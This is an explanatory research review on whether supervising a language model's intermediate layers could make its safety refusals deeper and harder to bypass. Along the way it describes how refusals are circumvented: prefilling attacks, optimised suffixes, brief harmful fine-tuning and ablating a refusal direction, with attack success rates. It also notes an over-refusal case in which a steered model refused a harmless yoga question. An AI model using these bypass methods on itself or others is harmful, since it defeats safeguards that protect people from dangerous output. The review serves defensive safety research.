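# Can supervising a language model's intermediate layers make its safety behaviour deeper and harder to bypass?

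## What does it mean to supervise an intermediate layer, and what would count as deeper safety?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers who turn such a model into an assistant also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. This safety training usually scores only the output text and does not directly constrain the dozens of intermediate steps that produce it. The resulting refusals are easy to get around. Attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove the refusals with a little further training.

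One proposed remedy is to add training objectives partway through the network, so that safety training also shapes the intermediate steps. The model may then learn an internal recognition of harm that the rest of its computation relies on, or it may learn a simpler trigger for refusal at each supervised point, which satisfies the objective but fails when conditions change. Both can produce the same results on a standard safety test, so the terms need careful definition.

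### From the output to the middle of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum of these vectors as a residual stream: every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. With $h_l$ for the hidden state after layer $l$, and $f_l$ for what that layer computes,

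$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L.$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $L$ is the number of layers. The function $f_l$ also uses the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out, through a mechanism called attention. After the last layer, an output head $g$ turns $h_L$ into a probability for every possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues note that information one layer writes into the residual stream persists until another layer deletes it. A sign that a request is harmful can therefore travel from layer 10 to layer 30 without any layer in between acting on it.

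Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output falls short of the target. For language models, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the desired next token. Backpropagation works back from the output through every layer to compute how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A loss at the output therefore trains all $L$ layers, but only indirectly, because the loss is the same for any content of $h_{12}$ that the layers above turn into the same output.

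An auxiliary loss is a second objective, attached here to an intermediate layer. The idea comes from image recognition. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, put a classifier on each hidden layer of an image network and added every classifier's error to the error at the output. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) treats "intermediate", "auxiliary" and "deep" supervision as names for the same thing. A slightly finer usage helps with safety: an auxiliary loss is one added objective, and deep supervision is training with such losses at several depths at once. The general objective is

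$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(h_L) + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \alpha_l \, \mathcal{L}_l(h_l),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_l$ is the loss at layer $l$ and $\alpha_l \ge 0$ is its weight. Setting every $\alpha_l$ to zero gives back ordinary training. For the weights $\theta_k$ of layer $k$, the training signal is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{\partial \theta_k} + \sum_{l=k}^{L-1} \alpha_l \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_l}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

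The sum starts at $l = k$, so each layer learns only from losses at that layer or above. A loss at layer 12 trains layers 1 to 12, because all of them helped to compute $h_{12}$; *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) makes this point about its own loss branches. The loss does not train layers 13 and up, so an auxiliary safety loss can make layer 12 carry a signal of harm but cannot make layer 13 use it. Only the output loss, or another auxiliary loss higher up, can do that. Lee and colleagues proved that if layer $m$ supports good classification, some setting of the layers above supports it equally well, since those layers could pass the features on unchanged. Their proof does not show that training finds such a setting.

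The added losses also compete with the output loss for the same weights. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained the layers of Llama models to predict the next token through one shared output head, so that the models could save computation by producing their output from an intermediate layer (early exit). Applying the loss to every layer at every training step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so they enabled the layers' losses in rotation or one at a time, and weighted the losses of later layers more heavily. Lee and colleagues had addressed the same concern by dropping a layer's loss from the sum once it fell below a threshold.

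### What a per-layer safety loss can reward

The formula leaves open what $\mathcal{L}_l$ measures. For safety there are four main candidates.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. Here the property is whether the request or text is harmful. The loss is the probe's error, and the model's own weights are trained to reduce it. Probes can already detect harm well in ordinary models trained without this loss. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) fitted a probe to each layer of the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B to detect harmful sequences of actions by AI agents. The macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over the classes, out of 100) peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and was 79.0 at the final layer.

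However, a model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from an intermediate layer. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance for six combinations of prompt and layer. That is a small number, but the result fits the gradient argument that what happens above the probe determines the answer.

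**The model refuses when its answer is read from layer $l$.** This loss applies an output head to $h_l$ and trains the early answer to be a refusal when the request is harmful. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) uses a version of it for a recurrent-depth model, a language model that applies the same block of layers several times, with each pass called a loop. The worry is that, because refusals open with a handful of stock phrases, layer $l$ can satisfy the loss with only enough information to choose "I cannot", which may be much less than it takes to recognise harm.

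**Hidden states match a safe reference.** The loss is a distance such as $\lVert h_l(x) - h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$, where the reference might come from a frozen copy of the model reading a plainly worded version of the same request. If the reference model refuses because of surface cues, the trained model learns to do the same. Representation rerouting reverses the aim and pushes hidden states on harmful text away from their original values.

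**The information needed to produce harm is gone.** *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) pushes the model's hidden states on harmful text towards random noise, so that an attacker can recover less by fine-tuning.

Training a layer to be readable conflicts with training it to erase harmful information, because a probe loss falls when $h_l$ holds more information about harm and an erasure loss falls when it holds less. Rosati and colleagues found that a linear probe for harmful text did significantly worse on their model than on the original. The conflict is only partial, because whether a text is harmful is a single bit, while the instructions for doing the harm take up far more, and a model could in principle lose the instructions and keep the bit. If only harmful text maps to noise, the noise itself marks the text as harmful. But a falling probe score counts as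 failure for one method and as partial success for the other, so no single probe reading can rank the two.

### Layers, tokens and weights

In safety research, "deep" can mean that safety reaches many layers of the network, extends far into the tokens of the answer, or survives changes to the weights. Rosati and colleagues use "depth" for the removal of harmful information across all layers. The better-known usage concerns tokens and comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024).

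They took 330 harmful instructions, paired each with a harmful answer, and compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models from which they came. At each position in the harmful answer they measured how far the two next-token distributions differed. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The arithmetic shows why this can look like success. For a harmful answer $a$ with first token $a_1$,

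$$\pi(a \mid x) = \pi(a_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi(a_{>1} \mid x, a_1).$$

Training can drive the whole product to zero by making the first factor zero, and leave the second as high as it ever was.

Two experiments by Qi and colleagues support this. In the first, the base Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". In the second, they gave the safety-trained chat model the opening of a harmful answer to continue, a technique called prefilling. It produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases after five prefilled tokens and 57.0% after forty. They attribute the pattern to the training data: people do not write examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning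 to penalise.

Their remedy was to supply the missing examples. Each one consisted of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They used 256 such triples, set $k$ to zero half the time and drew it evenly from 1 to 100 otherwise, and mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve usefulness. The results are in attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer:

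| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix added to the prompt (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix added to the prompt (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

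General helpfulness fell slightly, with the win rate against a reference model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. Attack success dropped most for varied sampling settings on the MaliciousInstruct requests. The success rate of prefilling, the attack that the new examples imitate, fell below 5% at every length tested, but optimised suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests.

The gain did not carry over to attacks that change the weights. In the original chat model, six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised attack success from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model with recovery training resisted somewhat better in several cases but remained vulnerable. A separate method, which penalises changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, kept attack success to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples. This method helps a company that runs fine-tuning as a service,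 but it does not protect against an attacker who has the weights and can choose the training loss.

Later work has both explained and complicated this result. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, note that once an answer has begun as a refusal, even a base model continues it with high probability, so the later tokens contribute little gradient. They also inserted a short harmful span in the middle of a refusal and showed that the model could then continue harmfully, even after a long safe opening. Measuring depth from the first token does not capture this failure. Defences have improved but remain incomplete. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of prefilling attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, while *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves most of the trained change from the opening tokens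 to an assessment that precedes the decision to answer. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, used prefilling to obtain harmful answers from every open-weight model they evaluated.

Safety behaviour that extends deeper into the answer's tokens is at most a reason to hope for safety that is deeper in the model's layers, and vice versa. Training on the recovery examples applies a loss only to the model's outputs, although the gradient reaches every layer. Conversely, a loss on layer 12 at the last token of the prompt does not supervise any token of the answer.

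### Telling recognition of harm from a trigger for refusal

A harm representation is information inside the model that a request or text is harmful. It persists when the text is reworded, and later computation uses it. A refusal shortcut is a feature that reduces a safety loss by tracking surface cues or triggering refusal, without representing the harm. Both lower the attack success rate on prompts like those in training, so that rate alone can't distinguish them.

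One tool is the refusal direction, a direction in the space of hidden states whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition induces it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models. They averaged the hidden states on 128 harmful instructions, subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones, and repeated this at every layer and at several token positions. From these candidates they kept the vector $r$ that best controlled refusal. With $\hat r$ for the same vector scaled to length one, removal means replacing every hidden state $h$ by

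$$h' = h - \hat r \, \hat r^{\top} h.$$

Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then largely stopped refusing. Adding $r$ had the reverse effect. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The other tool is a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It is needed because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a refusal gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Attack success rates are hard to compare across papers because papers define success differently. Qi and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if a judge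 model gives it the top score of five. Struppek and colleagues give the attacker five variants of each attack and count a success if any one works.

With these tools, the two kinds of feature lead to different predictions.

| Test | If training produced a harm representation | If training produced a refusal shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | The internal signal and the refusal both persist; harmless requests with alarming words get answers | The signal fades with the cue; harmless requests that contain the cue meet refusals |
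| Early exit | Refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, also at depths that had no loss | Refusals appear only at supervised depths, or fall on harmless requests too |
| Removing the refusal direction | Refusal may stop, but harm stays readable and still affects other behaviour | Refusal stops, and nothing else that the loss taught remains |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Safety takes many steps to remove, or returns quickly with retraining | A few steps remove it |

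Rewording is the cleanest of these tests, provided that the probe has not learned surface cues. If the harmful prompts in its training set are about explosives and the harmless ones about cooking, it can score well by detecting the topic. Azizi and colleagues guard against this in part with a benchmark that matches harmful and harmless prompts by topic. There is some sign that models represent the finer distinction between harmful and harmless prompts internally and then blur it. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), harmful prompts and wrongly refused harmless ones looked distinct at certain middle layers and overlapped more in later ones. That evidence comes from plots of hidden states, so it is suggestive at best.

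Early-exit results are easy to misread. A loss that rewards refusal at layer 12 trains the model for the early-exit test at layer 12, so passing there shows little more than that the training worked. Results at depths without a loss are more informative, and so is the refusal gap. Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a model can represent harm early and still need the later layers to act on it. In the recurrent-depth models of Azizi and colleagues, harm was almost as readable after one loop as after the last, although much of the refusal was missing after one loop.

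One problem with removing a direction is how the direction is constructed. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs by contrasting harmful and harmless instructions, and since the models refuse the harmful ones, it mixes harm with refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal from different token positions, and found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the internal sign of harm remains. Another problem is that refusal has more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, found that they were geometrically distinct, and found that several components of refusal remained after ablation. A model that still refuses after one vector is removed may therefore have a real representation of harm, or only a second trigger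 for refusal.

Fine-tuning attacks are the hardest to interpret, because they can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without affecting its ability to recognise them. After Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary chat model on harmful examples, the model was no longer safe, but a probe could still detect harm from its hidden states about as accurately as before. Quick loss of refusals is therefore evidence against the claim that later computation depends firmly on a harm representation, but not evidence that the information is absent. Probing the model before and after the attack is necessary to tell whether it lost the information or only the link between that information and refusal.

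## How do auxiliary losses at intermediate depth change the features they reach?

Whether a safety loss at layer 12 produces a harm representation or a refusal shortcut depends partly on how auxiliary losses change hidden states in general. Researchers have studied this for more than a decade, mostly in image classifiers, where the labels are objects such as "cat" or "truck" rather than "harmful". They agree that the label becomes easier to read at the supervised layer, but disagree about what the layers above lose as a result.

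### What deep supervision was for

Lee and colleagues wanted stronger gradients in the early layers of a network, and features there that separate the classes better. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one factor for every layer between the loss and the weights being trained. If each factor halves the signal, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth, and the early layers barely learn. The gradient from a loss attached halfway up the network passes through fewer layers to reach them.

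For the features, they reasoned that if a simple classifier does well on a layer's output, that output is a good basis for everything above it. The classifier's error can then train the layer directly. With $W$ for the weights of an $M$-layer network and $w^{(m)}$ for the classifier on layer $m$, they minimised

$$\lVert w^{(\text{out})}\rVert^2 + L(W, w^{(\text{out})}) + \sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \alpha_m \left[\lVert w^{(m)}\rVert^2 + \ell(W, w^{(m)}) - \gamma\right]_+ .$$

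$L$ and $\ell$ measure the classification error at the output and at layer $m$, and the squared norms keep the classifiers simple. The bracket $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero, so a layer's loss stops contributing once it falls to the threshold $\gamma$. The added losses reduced test error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 0.50% to 0.39%. The network without them also reached nearly zero training error, so the gain was in generalisation.

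Other groups soon confirmed a modest benefit but disagreed about its cause. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* used the extra classifier to counter vanishing gradients. It trained the network for 10 to 50 steps, then attached the classifier at the layer where the average gradient dropped below $10^{-7}$. In an eight-layer network this was the fourth layer, and the error on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell from 34.7% to 33.8%. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) used two auxiliary classifiers with a weight of 0.3 each and discarded them after training. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), found that networks with and without auxiliary classifiers progressed almost identically until both were accurate, and that the network with them did slightly better only near the end of training. Removing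 the lower classifier did no harm. The paper concludes that auxiliary classifiers act as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting.

The gradient argument has little force for today's language models. Looking back in 2025, Lee, Xie and colleagues, in *Beyond the Final Layer*, listed residual networks and normalisation layers among the later approaches to training deep networks. In a transformer, each layer adds to the residual stream, so the factor it contributes to the chain is

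$$\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_{l-1}} = I + \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial h_{l-1}},$$

and the identity matrix $I$ carries the gradient down even where $f_l$ contributes almost nothing. The case for an auxiliary safety loss therefore has to rest on the features it produces.

### How an early classifier can harm the final one

Let $g_{\text{out}}$ be the gradient of the output loss on some shared weights, and $g_l$ the gradient of the loss at layer $l$. A training step of small size $\eta$ against both changes the output loss by roughly

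$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} \approx -\eta \left( \lVert g_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 + \alpha_l \, g_{\text{out}} \cdot g_l \right).$$

The auxiliary loss speeds up learning at the output when the two gradients point in similar directions, and slows it down when they oppose each other. If $\alpha_l \, g_{\text{out}} \cdot g_l$ is less than $-\lVert g_{\text{out}} \rVert^2$, the step increases the output loss. *M2R2* (2025) describes such conflicts in models with several early exits, and reduces them by giving the exits their own adapter weights.

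Lee and colleagues had raised this worry but reported no interference in their experiments. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) did find interference, which they report in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*. They added a single intermediate classifier to networks that classify CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They placed it at one of six evenly spaced depths and gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's. In a ResNet, where each block adds its output to its input much as a transformer layer does, the extra classifier cut the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, and the drop was larger the closer the extra classifier was to the input.

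Their explanation is that a layer needs different features depending on how soon a classifier uses them. An early layer far from the output can keep detail that has no immediate use. If a classifier sits directly above that layer, training favours features that separate the classes immediately, and the layer loses detail that later layers would have combined.

Lee and colleagues probably missed this because their networks were shallower and their auxiliary losses vanished once small enough, whereas Huang and colleagues weighted the auxiliary and output losses equally. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* also let the auxiliary weight decay to zero, so only the output loss was being optimised by the end of training. Depth and a persistent auxiliary weight therefore both look like risk factors. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives*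 (2020) likewise warns that simple classifiers on hidden layers can lower the accuracy of very deep networks, and *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* reports that supervising too many layers makes a network converge too quickly and generalise worse.

A second architecture suffered much less. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers side by side. With $x_l$ for the features after layer $l$,

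$$\text{ResNet: } x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l), \qquad \text{DenseNet: } x_{l+1} = f_l([x_0, x_1, \dots, x_l]).$$

If the loss at layer $l$ removes information from $x_l$, later layers of the DenseNet can still read it from $x_{l-1}$. The final accuracy hardly depended on where the intermediate classifier was placed.

A ResNet lacks this protection. Information in its running sum persists until some layer deletes it, but the intermediate classifier reads the sum itself, and its loss trains the layers below to change what the sum contains. Once something is missing from $x_l$, no later layer has another copy. A transformer's residual stream works the same way for a single token, so the ResNet result is more relevant to language models.

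### Information collapse

Huang and colleagues inferred the loss of information from the drop in accuracy. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) measured the information loss in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, using a more extreme form of training.

They divided a 32-layer ResNet into $K$ modules and gave each module its own classifier and its own loss on the correct label. They also blocked the gradient between modules, so each module learned only from its own loss. This is called greedy training. The test error on CIFAR-10, a similar set of images in 10 classes, rose steeply with the number of modules.

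| Number of modules ($K$) | 1 (ordinary training) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

Next they froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to every layer. Probes on the early layers were far more accurate in the greedily trained networks than in the ordinarily trained ones, but accuracy improved very little after the first module or two. With ordinary training, accuracy rose gradually through all the layers, most of all in the later ones, and ended higher.

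So the network with better early features gave worse final answers. To find out why, they estimated two quantities at each layer. The mutual information $I(h, x)$ measures how much information the features $h$ retain about the input image $x$, and they estimated it by training a decoder to reconstruct the image. $I(h, y)$ measures how much information $h$ contains about the correct label $y$, however hard that information is to extract, and they estimated it by training a full convolutional network on the features. Under ordinary training, $I(h, x)$ fell gradually with depth while $I(h, y)$ stayed constant, so the network discarded only detail that was irrelevant to the label. Under greedy training, both fell within the first few modules.

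Later layers cannot repair this. If everything above layer $l$ depends on the image only through $h_l$, then

$$I(h_L, y) \le I(h_l, y),$$

because no processing creates information about the label that its input lacks. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small capacity of the early modules. A few layers can't extract everything in an image that helps to classify it, so they extract the easy part and drop the rest, including evidence that a deeper network could have used.

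The most important result in the image literature for anyone who plans to judge a safety loss by its probe scores is that the linear classifier's accuracy at the early layers went up while the total information about the label went down. A probe measures what a simple classifier can extract from the features, which is little guide to what a more powerful one could have extracted.

The remedy was to reward each module for preserving the input as well as for predicting the label. In the practical version of their loss, each module minimises

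$$-\lambda_1 I(h, x) - \lambda_2 I(h, y), \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0,$$

where a reconstruction error stands in for the first term and an ordinary classification loss (or a contrastive one) for the second. Performance dropped markedly as $\lambda_1$ approached zero, the setting that rewards the label alone. With both terms in place, local training came close to the accuracy of ordinary training while using 40% or less of the memory.

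These figures overstate the danger for an ordinary auxiliary loss. Wang and colleagues cut the early modules off from the output loss, whereas in deep supervision the output loss still reaches every layer and penalises removing anything the final answer needs. The 7% in the ResNet experiment is a better guide, though it may also be too high because that experiment weighted the losses equally.

### A different target, or a wider network

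If a label loss makes early layers specialise too soon, one option is to keep the loss where it is and change what it rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Deep Supervision*, note that the early layers of an image network normally learn edges and colours, and that training them to predict categories works against this. They instead trained intermediate layers to recognise two distorted copies of one image as the same. Let $u$ and $v$ be a layer's normalised outputs on the two copies of one image, and $B$ the set of all outputs in the batch except $u$. Each image then adds this term to the loss:

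$$-\log \frac{e^{\,u \cdot v/\tau}}{\sum_{b \in B} e^{\,u \cdot b/\tau}} .$$

The loss is small when the two copies of an image have similar outputs and different images have dissimilar outputs. $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The final layer keeps its usual label loss. On ImageNet, deep supervision with labels barely helped, while the contrastive version added about three points.

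| ImageNet accuracy | No auxiliary loss | Label loss at intermediate layers | Contrastive loss at intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.21% | 69.54% | 72.85% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.17% | 73.29% | 76.19% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.30% | 75.37% | 78.25% |

Label supervision didn't make the features transfer better either. When Zhang and colleagues reused the ResNet-50 in a system that locates objects in photographs, the system's average precision was 37.3 with label supervision and 37.4 without it.

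The comparison does not isolate the effect of the target. Most experiments used two contrastive methods, one of which also pairs images of the same class and therefore uses the labels. The intermediate layers were also read through small networks with added convolutional layers, so the layers themselves may not need to hold the result in its final form. Still, the label losses in this comparison did not harm the ResNets, unlike those of Huang and colleagues, so how the loss reads a layer and how much weight it has seem to matter about as much as its presence.

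Wang and colleagues blamed limited capacity, and *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, October 2026) supports that explanation. Mansur and Zylberberg trained image networks of four and eight layers one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next. They compared these with identical networks trained as a whole, at widths from a quarter of the standard number of channels to 32 times that number. The training loss, Barlow Twins, makes a network's outputs for two distorted copies of an image agree while keeping the components of the output from duplicating one another. To test the features, they classified CIFAR-10 images by their nearest neighbours.

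In narrow networks, ordinary training, which trains the whole network at once, was clearly better than layer-wise training. Widening the four-layer network to 32 times the standard width raised accuracy by 14.76 points under layer-wise training and 7.97 points under ordinary training, and the layer-wise version was then more accurate in all three runs. Widening the eight-layer network sixteenfold raised accuracy by 12.01 points under layer-wise training and 0.07 points under ordinary training, which left the two almost level.

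Some of this convergence comes from ordinary training getting worse. In one of the widest four-layer runs, accuracy under ordinary training peaked at 77.43% and then fell to 75.39%, while layer-wise training peaked at 78.29% and stayed there. When each network is scored at its peak accuracy, the difference at the greatest width is slight, and ordinary training still leads in the eight-layer networks. The networks lacked residual connections, and the loss used no labels. The experiments did not test whether width would protect a network from a greedy label loss, which rewards discarding everything except label information.

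### What early-exit losses do to language models

In language models, the closest relative of deep supervision is the early-exit loss of LayerSkip. With $g$ for the output head and $y$ for the correct next token, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(g(h_l), y), \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l = 1 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss and $e_l$ is the weight of layer $l$. In models trained without the auxiliary loss, predictions do not stabilise early. Elhoushi and colleagues decoded a prediction from every layer of a 32-layer Llama model as it completed a piece of code. A token needed 23.45 layers on average to reach its final prediction. For one token, the prediction was "range" as early as layer 7, changed between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

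Predictions are hard to read from intermediate layers partly because the output head was trained only on last-layer states, and intermediate layers may encode the answer in another form. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested this on Mistral 7B. The model's own head, applied directly to block 15's hidden states, agreed with the full model's prediction 5.5% of the time. A separate head, trained briefly on the same unchanged hidden states, agreed 30.2% of the time.

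A layer can be made readable by fitting a better reader or by changing the layer itself. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) calls these separate and joint training. Separate training first optimises the model for its final output, then freezes it and fits the exits, which protects the final layer. Fitting a probe to a finished model is an example. Joint training optimises everything together, which usually makes the final layer worse. A safety loss that trains the model's weights is a form of joint training.

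In LayerSkip, Elhoushi and colleagues continued pretraining existing Llama models with an early-exit loss and layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training. Their results show how large the effect of joint training can be. In the table, perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and NaturalQuestions requires open answers.

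| Model and exit point | Wikipedia perplexity, before and after | MMLU, before and after | NaturalQuestions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | 1,900 → 8.12 | 38.9% → 40.2% | 0.06% → 4.07% |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 32 (last) | 4.32 → 4.30 | 46.0% → 43.1% | 25.1% → 23.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 110,000 → 12.2 | 27.6% → 38.1% | 0% → 4.63% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 32 (last) | 5.63 → 5.38 | 66.5% → 60.5% | 30.3% → 27.5% |

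The middle layer went from producing gibberish to producing fluent text, but it still answered few open questions. An early-exit loss can apparently teach layer 16 the full model's fluency much more easily than its knowledge. At the last layer, perplexity held steady or improved while the knowledge scores fell, and Llama 3 8B also dropped from 54.2% to 45.0% on school mathematics problems. Average next-token loss would not have shown these declines. Some of the decline may come from the new training text rather than the early-exit loss, because the comparison models received no further training.

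Aligning a model's middle layers with its last one seems to harm newer models more. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that it did more damage to Llama 3 because much longer pretraining had made the middle layers less like the last one. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) tracked the Pythia model through pretraining and found the same trend. By the end, the middle layers formed a plateau of low similarity to the final output. Post-training for alignment and reasoning widened the gap further. Safety-trained chat models are therefore among those whose middle layers least resemble their output.

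Kapadia, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, isolated the effect of an exit loss more cleanly. They trained two 12-layer models to turn sentences into vectors for search, with the same architecture, data and teacher model, and gave only one of them an exit loss. With $e_l$ now standing for the average hidden state at layer $l$, scaled to length one, the main part of this loss is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \, \sigma\big(10\,(0.98 - \cos(e_l, e^{\text{teacher}}_{\text{final}}))\big),$$

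where $w_l$ is a layer weight and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It falls as each layer comes to resemble the teacher's final output. A second term does the same with the model's own final layer, and blocks the gradient through that layer so that the pull runs in one direction. The similarity of each layer to the model's own last layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, changed dramatically.

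| Layer | Without exit loss | With exit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.162 | 0.945 |
| 7 | 0.215 | 0.963 |
| 9 | 0.374 | 0.970 |
| 11 | 0.858 | 0.994 |
| 12 (last) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On a sentence similarity benchmark, early exit with this model reached a correlation of 0.760 with human judgements, against 0.777 for the other model at full depth. The effect of early exit varied in document search, where nearly every text left the network at layer 6. It made no difference on one collection, but on ArguAna, which tests argument retrieval, the score fell by 24.7% compared with running the same model to full depth. This suggests that a layer's output can be almost parallel to the final layer's and still lack information needed for difficult cases.

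Kapadia and colleagues also compared this loss with one that trains each layer of a small model to match a corresponding layer of a larger model. This second loss spreads the work evenly across the layers, and almost no inputs were ready to exit early: 0.0% for TinyBERT and 0.7% for a six-layer MiniLM. DistilBERT, which matches only the larger model's output, reached 71.5%. Supervising every layer can therefore make the answer form earlier or later, depending on whether the layers are trained to match the final output or the corresponding layers of a larger model.

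The weight and timing of the loss also matter. Bae's thesis, *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), studied recurrent-depth models with two loops. The usual weighting, which gives the first loop half the weight of the second, put too much emphasis on the intermediate output. When exit training came after the main training, reducing the first weight to a tenth of the second and training the first loop to imitate the second preserved the final output and left the first loop only 4.6 percentage points behind it. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024), the paper behind that chapter of the thesis, reports that training both loops together from the start significantly degraded the final output, even with a small weight on the first.

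*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) shows how narrowly a loss shapes what a layer can do. One of its recurrent-depth models was trained with a loss on a weighted mixture of the states after each loop, and another with a separate loss on every loop. Giving the output stage only the last loop's state raised the first model's prediction error by about 0.2 bits per byte of text but did not raise the second's. The first model ran all its loops whether the output stage received the mixture or only the last state, but its training had never required the last state to be usable alone.

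Training can also make intermediate layers contribute more to the prediction without a loss at the exits. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) pretrained models with layer dropout and found lower loss at every exit depth, because the remaining layers had to make predictions without the dropped ones. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) penalises the abrupt change that many models make in their last layer, which shifts more of the computation to the middle layers and improved performance on downstream tasks. Neither method specifies an answer that an intermediate layer should contain.

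### Predictions for a safety loss

A loss on harm labels at layer $l$ will most likely raise the accuracy of a harm probe at layer $l$, as every experiment above suggests. Because this result is expected, it would be weak evidence about safety. In the networks of Wang and colleagues, better-separated early features came with a worse final classifier.

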